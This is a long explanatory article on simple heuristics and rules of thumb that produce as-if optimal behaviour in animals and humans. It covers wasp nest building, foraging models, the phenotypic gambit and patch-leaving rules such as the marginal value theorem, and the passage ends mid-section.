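# Simple heuristics that produce as-if optimal behavior in animals and humans

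## Rules of thumb and as-if optimal behavior

In the study of animal behavior, a rule of thumb is a simple procedure that turns a few available cues into an action. Animals that follow these rules often do nearly as well as an ideal decision-maker with full information and unlimited ability to calculate. Biologists call this behavior "as-if optimal" because it closely or exactly matches what maximizing some quantity would yield. The term does not imply that anything inside the animal is maximizing. Psychologists study similar procedures in people, called heuristics, which ignore part of the available information.

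The paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest as a comb of hexagonal cells, adding one cell at a time, and must choose where along the comb's edge to put each new cell. Neighboring cells share walls, so the choice affects how much material the wasp needs. A cell that touches one existing cell needs five new walls, while a cell in a notch between three existing cells needs only three. A natural guess is that wasps choose sites to save material.

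Karsai and Penzes (2000), in *Optimality of cell arrangement and rules of thumb of cell initiation*, tested the hypothesis that wasps economize on material against the shapes of real nests, and it predicted them poorly. Up to the 15-cell stage, observers have seen only 18 arrangements of cells. Economy of material allows 155, according to the review *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005). A second hypothesis, that wasps make the nest as compact as possible, predicts the real shapes better, but some real nests are less compact than they could be.

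A building rule predicts more than either optimality hypothesis does, including the nests that are not optimal. Under this rule, the wasp adds each new cell at the site where the summed age of the existing walls is greatest. A site with more walls tends to have a larger sum, so the rule usually saves material. It predictably fails to do so when two very old walls have a greater summed age than three young ones. When several sites have the same number of walls, saving material gives no reason to prefer one, but the summed ages usually differ, so the rule picks a single site and therefore allows few shapes. By Hutchinson and Gigerenzer's count, the rule explains all the observed arrangements except one, which could plausibly result from a small error in following the rule.

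However, unexpected forms appear once a nest grows beyond 15 cells, perhaps because the wasp no longer visits every site or because small differences in age become harder to judge. *Ordering and topological defects in social wasps' nests*, a study of the related species *Polistes wattii*, points out that models of this type can only produce regular hexagonal combs, while real combs have irregularities. Harrison (2018), in *Self-Organized Structures*, later put age-based rules into a three-dimensional simulation. The simulated nests did not differ significantly from real ones in compactness or number of outer walls, though Harrison had added some building constraints after early simulated nests looked unnatural. Harrison still describes the wasps' building mechanism as not fully understood. Nobody in this work observed a wasp measuring the age of a wall, but the cue could plausibly be the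 scent that builders leave in the wall or the state of the larva inside the cell.

### Policy and mechanism

The wasp example involves both a policy and a mechanism, which are easy to confuse. A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that an observer can record, such as where a wasp adds the next cell to a given comb. A mechanism is the process inside the animal that produces the policy. The age rule is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and the shapes of finished nests test it only indirectly, through the policy.

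The test is indirect because different mechanisms can produce the same policy. For example, people can decide which of two two-digit numbers is larger by comparing the first digits and looking at the second digits only if the first are equal. They can also compare the two whole magnitudes. Both procedures always give the right answer, so the answers alone cannot show which one a person uses, but response times can. In 1967 Moyer and Landauer found that response times depend on the second digit even when the first digits differ, and Hutchinson and Gigerenzer conclude that people do not use the digit-by-digit procedure for this task.

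The policy can also make the mechanism seem far more elaborate than it is. A copepod, a tiny planktonic crustacean, swims between two lamps along a curve that looks as if two forces produced it, each proportional to the brightness of a lamp divided by the square of its distance. The animal follows this curve by turning until as much light as possible falls on its flat eye, without needing to calculate any forces.

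The other extreme is internal optimization, in which a mechanism represents the options and their expected results, compares them and picks the best. People can do this, at least with pencil and paper. But behavior that looks optimal is weak evidence of internal optimization, because a rule of thumb may produce the same choices in all the situations an observer records.

### The parts of an optimality model

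A policy is optimal only relative to a set of alternatives and a measure for comparing them. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) divides the assumptions of an optimality model into three kinds. Decision assumptions list the options the animal controls. Currency assumptions name the quantity the animal is assumed to maximize, such as net energy per unit of time. Constraint assumptions set the limits on the animal, including what it knows.

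The prey model, one of the two basic models of foraging, shows how options, currency and constraints fit together. A forager meets prey items one after another and either attacks or ignores each one. The options are the probabilities *p*ᵢ of attacking each type of prey *i*. The currency is the long-term average rate of energy intake. The constraints are that the forager cannot search while it handles prey, and that it meets items of type *i* at random at an average rate λᵢ per second of search. Each item of type *i* yields energy *e*ᵢ and takes time *h*ᵢ to handle. The forager also has complete information, meaning that it recognizes every type on sight and knows all of these quantities.

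For each second of searching, the forager gains Σλᵢ*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ units of energy and spends Σλᵢ*p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ further seconds on handling. If we leave out the energy cost of the search itself, its rate of intake is

*R* = Σλᵢ*p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (1 + Σλᵢ*p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ).

To maximize *R*, a forager should rank the prey types by profitability, *e*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ, and go down the list, accepting each type as long as its profitability exceeds the rate that the better types would give on their own. It should always take an accepted type and never take a rejected one. A poor type therefore does not become worth taking just because it is common.

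Energy will not do as a currency when the options also differ in danger. McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, consider a vole that can stay under cover or come out for a piece of food. Let *x* be its energy reserves, *e* the energy in the food and *z* the probability that a predator kills it in the open, and let the vole use up one unit of reserves either way. Write *V*(*x*) for the number of surviving offspring that a vole with reserves *x* can expect to produce from the next moment on. The vole does better to come out if

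*V*(*x* + *e* − 1) − *V*(*x* − 1) > *z* · *V*(*x* + *e* − 1).

The left side is the food's value, counted in offspring. The right side is the chance of death times the number of offspring the vole would lose by dying. If each extra unit of reserves increases *V*, but by less than the unit before, the left side falls and the right side rises as the vole gets fatter. The best policy is then to come out when reserves are below a critical level and stay hidden when they are above it.

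To find that level, the biologist has to know *V*, which for a vole that feeds all day means starting from its prospects at dusk and calculating backward, one step at a time. The vole could follow the policy without calculating anything if its hunger overcame its fear at about the right level of reserves. Stephens makes a similar point about the other basic foraging model, which concerns when to leave a patch of food: the animal need not decide when to leave by using the mathematical condition that identifies the best moment.

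### How near is near-optimal?

The natural measure of how close a rule comes to the optimum is the shortfall in payoff. If the best policy yields *V\** in the chosen currency and the rule yields *V*, the shortfall is 1 − *V*/*V\**. The difference in behavior between the rule and the best policy can be a very poor guide to the shortfall.

Some invented figures for the prey model illustrate this. Suppose a bird finds one large and one small item in every ten seconds of search. The large item yields 10 joules and takes 5 seconds to handle, while the small one yields 2.8 joules and takes 4 seconds. A bird that takes only large items gets 10 joules every 15 seconds, or 0.667 joules per second. A bird that takes both gets 12.8 joules every 19 seconds, or 0.674 joules per second. The best policy is therefore to take every small item, but a bird that refuses them all loses only about 1 percent of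 its potential intake. If the small item yielded 8 joules instead, refusing it would reduce intake by about 30 percent.

Stephens reports that experiments have consistently rejected the prey model's all-or-nothing prediction. Animals typically shift their preferences gradually instead of switching suddenly from taking everything to taking only the best. Near the switching point, though, taking the wrong item reduces intake very little, so the model can fail to describe an animal's behavior even while its intake stays close to the maximum. Researchers have to measure whether it does. An earlier tabulation by Stephens and Krebs found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits in 125 studies of the two basic foraging models. Many of those studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions, and the count does not show how much food the animals lost.

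In *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* (Zhang and Geisler, 2025), four observers looked at a noisy display for a quarter of a second and then reported whether a faint target was present and, if so, at which of 19 places. Eyesight is sharpest at the center of gaze, so the statistically best rule weights the evidence from each place by how visible a target would be there. It also adjusts for how likely a target is to appear there. It seems implausible that the observers could learn all of these quantities during the experiment and apply them exactly. But in simulations, a crude rule that treated every place as equally visible was almost exactly as accurate as the best rule over a wide range of conditions.

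The observers scored slightly above the calculated optimum, even though they were worse than the optimal rule at finding targets in the very center. Nobody can beat a true optimum, so some assumption behind the calculation had to be wrong. Zhang and Geisler had assumed that random noise in the visual system is independent from place to place, and they show that correlated noise could account for the difference. An optimum is the best policy only under a given set of constraints, so a mistake about the constraints changes the score of every rule compared with it.

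The choice of currency matters just as much, and a claim that behavior is near-optimal is incomplete without it. In one model, McNamara and colleagues consider an animal that must survive the night on the energy it has stored by dusk. As an approximation, they assume it will have no future offspring if its reserves at dusk are no greater than the amount it will burn overnight. A 1 percent shortfall in food could mean a total loss of future offspring for an animal close to that threshold, but might make no difference to one with ample reserves.

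### Two research traditions

Biologists and psychologists approached these questions differently. West, Dall and colleagues, in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century*, date behavioral ecology to the 1960s and 1970s, when evolutionary theory and ecology entered the study of animal behavior. Optimal foraging theory developed in the same period. Its practitioners wanted to know what a behavior is for, so they started from the optimum and mostly did not study the mechanism. They assumed that neither an animal's genetics nor its psychology keeps its behavior far from the best available. The genetic part of this assumption is called the phenotypic gambit. Most of these biologists believe that animals use rules of thumb, but Hutchinson and Gigerenzer suggest that many of them see such rules mainly as a possible excuse when an optimality model fits only roughly.

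The psychological tradition goes back to Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited information, time and ability to calculate, which he called bounded rationality. His best-known rule is satisficing, in which a person sets a threshold, examines the options as they come, and takes the first one that meets it, without needing to know all the options. From the 1990s the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and a research group in Berlin developed this idea into a research program on precisely specified heuristics. One of these, Take The Best, is a rule for choosing between two options using the first cue that tells them apart.

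The two traditions overlap more than this history suggests. Biologists who model mate choice have long considered a rule by which a female accepts the first male above a preset standard, which is satisficing. In the appendix to his 1956 paper on satisficing, Simon used an optimality calculation to set the threshold. A rule can be simple to follow even if the best value for its one adjustable number is hard to find, and natural selection or trial and error may produce that value.

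### Ecological rationality

Whether a rule performs well depends on where the animal or person uses it. Gigerenzer's group uses the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a rule and the statistical structure of its environment. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer argue that it makes little sense to call a heuristic good or bad without specifying both the environment and the currency, meaning the measure of performance. Many birds, for example, prefer to sit on the largest egg available, and McNamara and colleagues think this preference probably serves them well in the wild. But the same birds may try to incubate an artificial object much too large to be an egg.

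Calling a rule ecologically rational is a weaker claim than calling it an adaptation. A rule is an adaptation only if natural selection shaped it for the task in question, but it is ecologically rational if it does well in a particular environment, even an imaginary one. Finding an environment where people's heuristic works is therefore a poor argument that the heuristic evolved there. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer compare this reasoning to an old illustration that explained the pink of flamingos as camouflage against the sunset.

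If each rule works only in the right surroundings, creatures that move between environments also need a way to match rules to surroundings. *Cognitive success* raises this objection using the recognition heuristic, which is to bet on the option one recognizes. The heuristic works where recognition points to the right answer more than half the time, but a person in a new environment doesn't know in advance whether it does. Natural selection can match an animal's rules to a habitat that has stayed much the same over many generations. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer expect people to make the match by learning or reasoning, which requires feedback or at least some resemblance between the new environment and an old one.

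## The phenotypic gambit and what it assumes about mechanism

Biologists who predict an animal's behavior from its payoffs usually know little about the genes behind it. They rely on the phenotypic gambit, which Alan Grafen named in 1984. The modeler treats a trait as if it had the simplest possible genetics. Each individual carries one copy of a single gene, each strategy has its own version of that gene (an allele), and offspring inherit their parent's strategy intact. A strategy's payoff is the number of offspring it leaves, and mutation supplies every strategy often enough to give it a chance to spread. Modelers want this shortcut because, as Osinga and Marshall explain, fitness often depends on many genes, and the number of phenotypes a fuller model has to cover can grow exponentially with the number of genes.

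Under these assumptions, the strategy that leaves the most offspring per individual takes over. If two strategies leave *w*₁ and *w*₂ offspring per individual, the ratio of their numbers is multiplied by *w*₁/*w*₂ every generation. A strategy with a 1 percent advantage takes about 920 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent.

Real genetics is rarely as simple as the gambit assumes, so the gambit works only if four premises are approximately true. Heritable variation must include the best strategy or one close to it. The genetic system must allow that strategy to become common. Selection must have had enough time in a fairly stable environment. Finally, the biologist must have chosen the right currency.

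If the premises hold, a biologist can work out which of the available policies has the highest payoff and predict that animals will follow it. The prediction does not specify a mechanism, because an allele's spread depends on how many offspring its bearers leave, whether it works through a reflex or a calculation. *Irrational choice and the value of information* uses this separation of policy from mechanism to answer critics such as Gigerenzer, who object that optimization requires calculations too hard for a creature acting in real time. The paper accepts this objection to theories about the processes that control behavior, but considers it irrelevant to models that predict what those processes achieve.

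### When genetics changes the outcome

The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses sickle-cell anemia to illustrate the genetic problem in *Fitness maximization*. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele have the best phenotype, because one copy protects against malaria while two cause sickle-cell anemia. But when both parents have one copy, on average half of their children inherit either no copies or two. Suppose that malaria reduces the number of offspring of people without the allele by a tenth, and that people with two copies have no offspring. With these invented figures, selection holds the allele at a frequency of 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. Only about 17 percent of newborns then have the best phenotype, and selection on these two alleles will not increase that share.

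The problem also arises when payoffs depend on what others do. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, shows that the map from genes to phenotypes can change evolution in ways that a model of phenotypes alone cannot predict or explain. An invented version of the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animal conflict, illustrates this.

Two animals meet over a resource worth *V* offspring. A hawk always fights, and a dove retreats from a hawk but shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the resource or suffering an injury that costs *C* offspring. Let *V* = 1 and *C* = 4, and let *h* be the share of hawks in the population. The average payoffs, added to some baseline number of offspring, are

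hawk: 1 − 2.5*h*  dove: 0.5 − 0.5*h*.

Hawks and doves do equally well when *h*, the proportion of hawks, equals *V*/*C*, which here is one quarter. Doves do better when hawks are more common than that, and hawks do better when they are rarer. The gambit therefore predicts a population with one quarter hawks.

Now suppose that each animal carries two copies of the relevant gene, which has two alleles. Animals with one of each are doves, and all the others are hawks. If mating is random, at most half of the offspring can have one of each, so at least half are always hawks. Doves then always do better than hawks. The rarer allele spreads because its carriers are more often doves, until the two alleles are equally common. The population settles at half hawks, even though hawks have a payoff of −0.25 and doves +0.25. A biologist who relied on the gambit would conclude that an injury lowers an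 animal's payoff by twice the value of the resource, when it actually lowers it by four times that value.

A defender of the gambit can reply that this is only a temporary stop. A new allele that made every carrier a dove would spread until the share of hawks fell to one quarter. Peter Hammerstein developed this idea in his "streetcar theory," in which a population may halt at several stops, but new mutations eventually move it on until it reaches a stop where the phenotypes are optimal. Rubin doubts that this rescues the gambit in general, arguing that under some plausible assumptions about genetics, phenotypic predictions fail to match evolutionary outcomes even in the long term.

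It is harder to establish how often genes constrain the evolution of behavior in nature. Rittschof and Robinson (2014), in *Genomics*, note that distantly related species have evolved very similar behavior despite differences in their hormones and brain structures, which supports the gambit. But studies of different species also repeatedly implicate the same genes. For example, variants of one gene affect foraging in fruit flies, and the activity of its counterpart in honeybees differs between the brains of foragers and those of bees that do not yet forage. This could mean that behavior can evolve only along a few genetic routes, or simply that some genes respond readily to selection.

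Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011), in *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, suggest testing the assumption on behavior with a simple molecular basis. In possums and silverfish, sperm swim more efficiently in pairs, although only one can fertilize the egg. Each sperm has to join a partner and later separate from it, without a brain. In systems like this, researchers can measure the effect of single mutations, find out which variants were available to selection, and check whether the genetics altered the result.

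Theorists also disagree about whether selection maximizes anything in general. Birch cites a 1964 model by Moran in which two genes affect fitness and selection alone reduces the population's average fitness. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen describes his later project to link population genetics to fitness optimization by mathematical proof. Birch thinks optimality models can be useful sources of hypotheses even if no universal maximization principle is true. Biologists would then have to test each prediction separately, because they would have no general guarantee that selection reaches the optimum.

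### The behavioral gambit

Even if genes impose no limits, an animal's psychology may. Much behavior is flexible, and animals learn it during their lifetimes. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) point out that standard optimality models ignore this learning and so implicitly assume that it does not keep animals from the best behavior. They call this assumption the behavioral gambit and say that it is sometimes wrong.

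In the ephemeral reward task, for example, an animal chooses between two stimuli, A and B, each holding an identical bit of food. If it chooses A, it eats that food and the trial ends. If it chooses B, it eats that food and can then take the food on A as well, which doubles the reward. *The ephemeral reward task* (Zentall, Case and colleagues, 2018) reports that parrots and cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, easily learn to choose B, while pigeons and rats fail unless the experimenters discourage impulsive choices.

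A simple learning rule could explain the failure. If an animal credits each stimulus only with the food it eats there, A and B look equally good, because the extra food comes from A. A biologist who considered only the payoffs would predict that every species chooses B. Pigeons and rats can learn the task under other conditions, which suggests that the obstacle lies in how they learn.

*The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) presents a model that can learn optimal behavior in a wide variety of ecologically relevant circumstances. It does so by chaining, in which a stimulus that leads to food acquires value and can then reward the action that came before it. In principle, a learner of this kind could solve the ephemeral reward task, because the sight of food still on A would reward the choice of B. Whether the behavioral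 gambit is safe may therefore depend on the learning rule.

Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau recommend modeling selection as acting on the mechanism instead of on the behavior it produces. This can change what a model predicts. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* models individuals that learn how to act during contests such as the Hawk–Dove game. Selection favors learners that overrate their preferred action, because unbiased learners are open to exploitation. A model that assumed every individual played the best strategy could not represent this bias.

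### Selection on rules instead of single acts

When an animal does badly in an experiment, its rule may still be a good one. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, argue that what matters to selection is how a rule performs in terms of reproductive success in the environment where it evolved. In the simplest case, the value of a rule *r* is

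*W*(*r*) = Σ *f*(*s*) · *w*(*r*, *s*),

where *f*(*s*) is how often situation *s* arises and *w*(*r*, *s*) is how well the rule does in it. If a laboratory creates a situation that never arose in the animal's past, *f*(*s*) is zero and selection has had no opportunity to improve behavior there. Two rules can be equally good in the wild and very different in the laboratory. Houston and colleagues use this point to interpret experiments in which animals seem to follow the matching law, dividing their choices in proportion to the rewards obtained, instead of maximizing their gains.

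A good rule can also serve some individuals badly in its natural environment. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* models individuals who learn about the world by trying things. Those with bad early luck become too cautious to discover their mistake, while those who are too optimistic keep exploring and tend to correct themselves. Even the optimal learning rule therefore leaves a substantial minority too pessimistic. A more optimistic rule would have a lower average payoff, so selection would remove it.

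Houston and colleagues also consider that the biologist may have miscalculated the optimum by studying too simple a setting. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) gives an example. Rational choice theory requires that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The paper shows that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can violate this requirement if an option may soon disappear or a better one may soon return. The current options then carry information about the food available later, which can change which option is best.

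### Biases in a fluctuating world

In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues extend this reasoning to a range of apparent errors. They argue that natural conditions vary but tend to persist, so current conditions help predict future ones. A rule that exploits this pattern can lead to errors in an experiment that removes it.

Honeybees trained on a 50 percent sugar solution are more likely to abandon a feeder that now provides 20 percent than bees that have had 20 percent all along. This is a successive contrast effect, in which an animal's response to present conditions depends on whether earlier ones were better or worse. The effect can make sense when conditions switch between rich and poor, although it looks irrational because both groups face the same feeder. Suppose a poor spell ends with probability *c* each day. Poor spells then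 last an average of 1/*c* days, which is 2 days if *c* is 0.5 and 20 days if *c* is 0.05. An animal that does not know *c* can learn about it from experience. If it has known mostly rich conditions, it has reason to expect them back soon and may do best to save its effort until then. An animal used to poor conditions has less to gain by waiting. Standard laboratory procedures remove any connection between past and future conditions, so the same response no longer helps.

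State-dependent valuation is another such bias. When birds, insects and fish choose between two food sources, they prefer the one they learned about while hungry, even when both are equally profitable and, in some experiments, even when the other is better. In evolutionary simulations, this bias evolves if the environment changes slowly between rich and poor conditions, the best option differs between them, and the animal cannot directly perceive which conditions it is in. Hunger then indicates poor conditions, when choosing correctly matters most for fitness, so selection favors learning more strongly from food eaten while hungry. An experimenter who controls the animal's hunger breaks the link between hunger and the state of the environment.

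These explanations are plausible, but a good fit is easy to obtain when the modeler starts from a known bias and adds features to the environment until a model predicts the bias. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may fit equally well and that the models need to predict something new, such as which species should show a bias most strongly. They expect many biases to be stronger in species that depend on clumped, short-lived food, such as nectar or fruit, than in grazing animals with a steady supply.

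Researchers have found successive contrast effects in honeybees, bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but not in goldfish, toads, pond turtles, chickens or pigeons. The difference could reflect ecology or mechanisms inherited from common ancestors. A convincing comparison would need to measure both how much each species' food supply fluctuates and how strong its contrast effect is.

Experiments could distinguish between the explanations more directly. Researchers could expose groups of animals to different probabilities of switching between rich and poor conditions and see whether the bias changes as the model predicts. This works only if the animals can adjust within their lifetimes. For biases that change only by evolution, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues suggest breeding fruit flies or nematode worms for many generations under different patterns of change. If the bias evolved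 regardless of the pattern, that would be evidence against the model's explanation.

### Treating organisms as agents

Biologists in this field often describe what an animal is "trying" to do, even when they make no claim about its mind. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when such language is scientifically justified. According to Birch's review of the book, Okasha's main answer is adaptedness, meaning that the organism's adaptations all contribute to a single purpose, such as reproduction. Most animal groups do not meet this condition, because selection among their members favors adaptations that serve different purposes. Flexible behavior, and behavior that reaches the same end point despite disturbances, are further reasons to treat an organism as an agent, but Okasha does not consider them essential.

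Birch objects that a watch's parts also serve a common purpose, yet nobody finds it useful to describe a watch as an agent pursuing a goal. He thinks the description suits organisms because they are adapted and also behave flexibly. A flexible animal faces something like a choice between options, and fitness provides a standard for judging the choice.

Okasha argues that many supposed cases of evolved irrationality disappear once the theorist describes the options or the animal's interests more carefully, but an example from the economist Arthur Robson does not. Lottery A gives an organism either 1 or 9 offspring with equal probability, and lottery B gives either 1 or 8. An individual that wants more offspring should never choose B. But suppose everyone who chooses A shares a single coin toss each generation, as when a harsh winter affects a whole population, while each individual that chooses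 B gets its own toss.

In a large population, the B type then multiplies by about 4.5 every generation. The A type multiplies by 9 in good generations and by 1 in bad ones, so its typical growth factor is √(9 × 1) = 3. After five good generations and five bad ones, each original A has about 59,000 descendants and each original B about 3.4 million. Selection therefore favors the allele for B, and no choice of utility function can make the individual's preference for B rational by the usual standards. The genetics here is as simple as the phenotypic gambit requires, but a biologist who used an individual's expected number of offspring as the currency would wrongly predict that selection favors A.

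Robson and Larry Samuelson have speculated that such a process explains why people worry more about epidemics and air accidents than about driving or diet. Risks beyond a person's control tend to affect many people at once, so lack of control might be a cue for shared risk. Birch thinks the idea is worth following up with experiments on how often animals can influence which kind of risk they face, and how they choose when they can.

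## Patch-leaving rules and the marginal value theorem

Many animals feed in patches, such as berry bushes or aphid colonies, that yield less and less as the animal depletes them. Eventually the animal does better to travel to a fresh patch. Biologists have calculated the best time to leave and proposed departure rules simple enough for a wasp to follow. Patch leaving therefore shows in some detail how an optimal policy relates to the mechanisms that might produce it.

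### Deriving the theorem

In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which identifies the departure time that maximizes a forager's long-run rate of energy intake. Suppose that all patches are alike and that travel from one to the next takes a time τ. A forager that stays for a time *T* in each patch gets *G*(*T*) units of food there. It burns energy at a constant rate *s*, whether it is feeding or traveling. Its net rate of intake is

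*R*(*T*) = *G*(*T*)/(τ + *T*) − *s*.

Let *r*(*T*) be the rate at which food comes in after a time *T* in the patch, which is the slope of *G*. Differentiating *R* gives

d*R*/d*T* = [*r*(*T*) − *s* − *R*(*T*)] / (τ + *T*).

Staying a little longer therefore raises the long-run average rate, *R*(*T*), as long as the net intake rate in the patch, *r*(*T*) − *s*, is higher than *R*(*T*), and lowers it once the net intake rate is lower. The best time to leave is when the two rates are equal.

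If patches differ and the forager recognizes each type, the same calculation applies to every type. An extra minute in any patch is a minute the forager could have spent foraging at the habitat's best average rate. It should therefore leave all patches at the same intake rate, which means staying longer in rich ones. It should also stay longer in every patch when travel takes more time, because longer travel lowers the average rate.

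Davidson and El Hady (2018), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, use figures that make a convenient example. If we read their unit of time as a minute, a fresh patch yields 9.439 units of food per minute, and the yield decays exponentially with a time constant of 5 minutes:

*r*(*t*) = 9.439*e*^(−*t*/5).

Travel takes 5 minutes and the running cost is 1 unit per minute. The best average rate after costs is 2 units per minute, so the forager should leave when its intake rate before costs has fallen to 3 units per minute. That happens after 5 ln(9.439/3), or about 5.7 minutes. By then it has eaten 32.2 of the 47.2 units in the patch. It burns 10.7 units over the 10.7-minute cycle, which leaves a net rate of 2 units per minute.

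The constant loss per minute does not affect the best departure time in this example, because it is the same in the patch and during travel. But if the journey took 10 minutes instead of 5, the best stay would increase to about 7.5 minutes. Moderate errors in departure time reduce the rate of gain only slightly. A forager that always left after 4 minutes or after 8 would still gain about 1.9 units per minute, 5 or 6 percent below the maximum.

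### What the forager would have to know

To apply the theorem literally, a forager must compare its current intake rate with the best average rate available in the habitat. That average depends on the quality of all the patches, the travel time between them and the forager's own departure policy. Wajnberg (2006), in *Time allocation strategies in insect parasitoids*, considers it unlikely that animals in nature have such complete information.

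The current rate of gain is also a problem, because most food comes in separate items. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, notes that a predator's total catch rises in steps, so the slope of the catch curve is zero almost all the time. A modeler can use the average gain over many patches instead, but the theorem then gives a departure time fixed in advance, which ignores what the forager finds in each patch. Habitats with the same average gain curve can also require different departure rules. Green concludes that the theorem does not give the forager a usable rule for when to leave.

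A forager that estimates the current rate from its finds, and leaves when the estimate falls to the average, can do very badly. Suppose that one patch in five yields 4 items per minute for ten minutes and then runs out, while the others are empty. All patches look alike, and travel takes 5 minutes. The best achievable average is about 1 item per minute. On arrival, the forager can expect only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 items per minute, so it would leave every patch immediately and never eat. It would do much better to search for about 50 seconds and leave only if it finds nothing, because a single find identifies a good patch.

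John McNamara gave a condition in 1982 that takes this value of information into account. Write γ for the best long-run average rate. The forager should stay as long as it has some plan for which

expected further gain − γ × expected further time in the patch

is positive. In the example, a short search passes this test even though the expected rate on arrival is below γ. Green finds the condition difficult to apply to particular cases and sees its main use as confirming that rules found by other methods are the best possible.

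### Simple rules for leaving

Ecologists proposed several rules that avoid these calculations. Much of the work concerns parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects, called hosts. For a wasp, a patch is a cluster of hosts, and the quantity to maximize is usually offspring per unit of time.

Under the fixed-number rule, the forager counts its finds and leaves when the count reaches *n*. This works well if all patches start with the same number of items, because the count then shows how many remain. If the starting number varies, the rule works badly because the forager leaves rich patches quickly, lingers in poor ones, and may never leave a patch that holds fewer than *n* items.

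A forager using the fixed-time rule only needs to track time, because it leaves each patch a set time after arriving, regardless of what it has found. This is the best policy when items are scattered over the patches independently and at random, so that the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution.

A forager using the giving-up-time rule leaves a patch when a set time has passed since its last find. Finds come faster in rich patches, so the forager stays longer there without having to estimate anything. The rule does well where items are clumped, with many in some patches and few in others.

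Jeffrey Waage proposed a more flexible rule in 1979 from his work on the parasitoid *Nemeritis canescens*. A wasp enters a patch with a level of responsiveness that depends on the scent of the hosts, and it turns back sharply whenever it reaches the edge. The level falls steadily with time and jumps up each time the wasp lays an egg. Once it reaches a threshold, the wasp no longer turns back and so leaves the patch. As Wajnberg sets it out, the length of the stay is

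*T* = (*aP* + Σ*I*ᵢ − *r*\*) / *b*,

where *P* is the number of hosts, *a* relates that number to the strength of the scent, *I*ᵢ is the boost from the *i*th egg, *r*\* is the threshold and *b* is the rate of decline. Suppose that a wasp starts 10 units above the threshold, loses 1 unit per minute and gains 4 units per egg. If it finds no hosts, it leaves after 10 minutes. If it lays three eggs before its responsiveness runs out, it leaves after 22 minutes.

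This is called an incremental rule because each find adds to the stay. During a run of quick finds, Waage's boosts accumulate, whereas the giving-up-time rule resets the clock to the same starting point after every find. Waage supposed, though, that eggs laid in quick succession give smaller boosts. One cannot determine all the quantities in the equation from departure times alone, because doubling all of them except *P* leaves *T* unchanged.

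Under a decremental or count-down rule, each find brings departure closer. Gerard Driessen and colleagues proposed it in 1995 because some wasps leave sooner after finding hosts. *Cardiochiles nigriceps*, for example, leaves immediately after laying a single egg. In *Patch leaving in humans*, Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008) compare incremental and decremental rules to a clockwork egg timer that the animal winds up on arrival, leaving when it rings. Each find winds the timer further up under an incremental rule and winds it down under a decremental one. The decremental rule suits habitats where patches hold similar numbers of items.

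### Should a find lengthen or shorten the stay?

In 1981 Yoh Iwasa, Masahiko Higashi and Norio Yamamura showed that the best rule for leaving a patch depends on how much patches vary in the number of items they hold. They assumed that the forager knows how this number varies from patch to patch and searches at random, so that its chance of finding something is proportional to the number of items left. The best policy then depends only on the number of finds so far and the time spent in the patch, not on when each find occurred.

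The reason becomes clear from the number of items that the forager should expect to remain. Let *m* be the average number of items in a fresh patch, *n* the number it has found, and *q* the probability that any given item is still undiscovered after the time it has spent searching. The expected number left is

- *m* − *n* if every patch starts with exactly *m* items;
- *qm* if the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution;
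- *q*(*k* + *n*)/(*k*/*m* + 1 − *q*) if items are clumped according to a negative binomial distribution, where a smaller *k* means stronger clumping.

As the number of finds, *n*, increases, the first expression decreases, the second stays the same and the third increases. For example, suppose patches hold 10 items on average and the forager has searched long enough to have a 50% chance of finding any given item. In the clumped case below, *k* is 2, which makes the variance six times the mean.

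| Items per patch | Expected number left after 3 finds | Expected number left after 7 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Poisson | 5 | 5 |
| Clumped | 3.6 | 6.4 |

Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, describe two opposing effects of finding an item. The find depletes the patch, but it is also evidence that the patch was rich to begin with. When all patches are the same, there is nothing to learn about their quality, so only the depletion matters and the forager should use a decremental rule. With a Poisson distribution, the two effects cancel exactly, and the forager should leave after a fixed time. When items are clumped, the evidence outweighs the depletion, and the forager should use an incremental rule.

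Kilpatrick and colleagues also derive the calculation an ideal forager would make if there were only two types of patch and depletion were negligible. If good patches yield λ_H items per unit of time and poor ones λ_L, the log odds that the current patch is good rise by ln(λ_H/λ_L) with each find and fall by λ_H − λ_L per unit of time between finds. A forager that leaves when the log odds reach a threshold is following an incremental rule like Waage's, in which responsiveness takes the place of the log odds. An insect could thus behave much like this ideal forager while responding only to scent, eggs laid and the passage of time.

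### How close simple rules come to the optimum

In *Optimal Foraging and Functional Response*, Green reached a similar result by computing the best rule and comparing it with Waage's. The model predator searches each patch systematically and takes one unit of time to cover it. Half of the patches contain 2 prey on average and half contain 8, and travel takes one eighth of a unit. The rate of finding prey does not decline until the patch is finished, so the only reason to leave early is evidence that the patch is poor.

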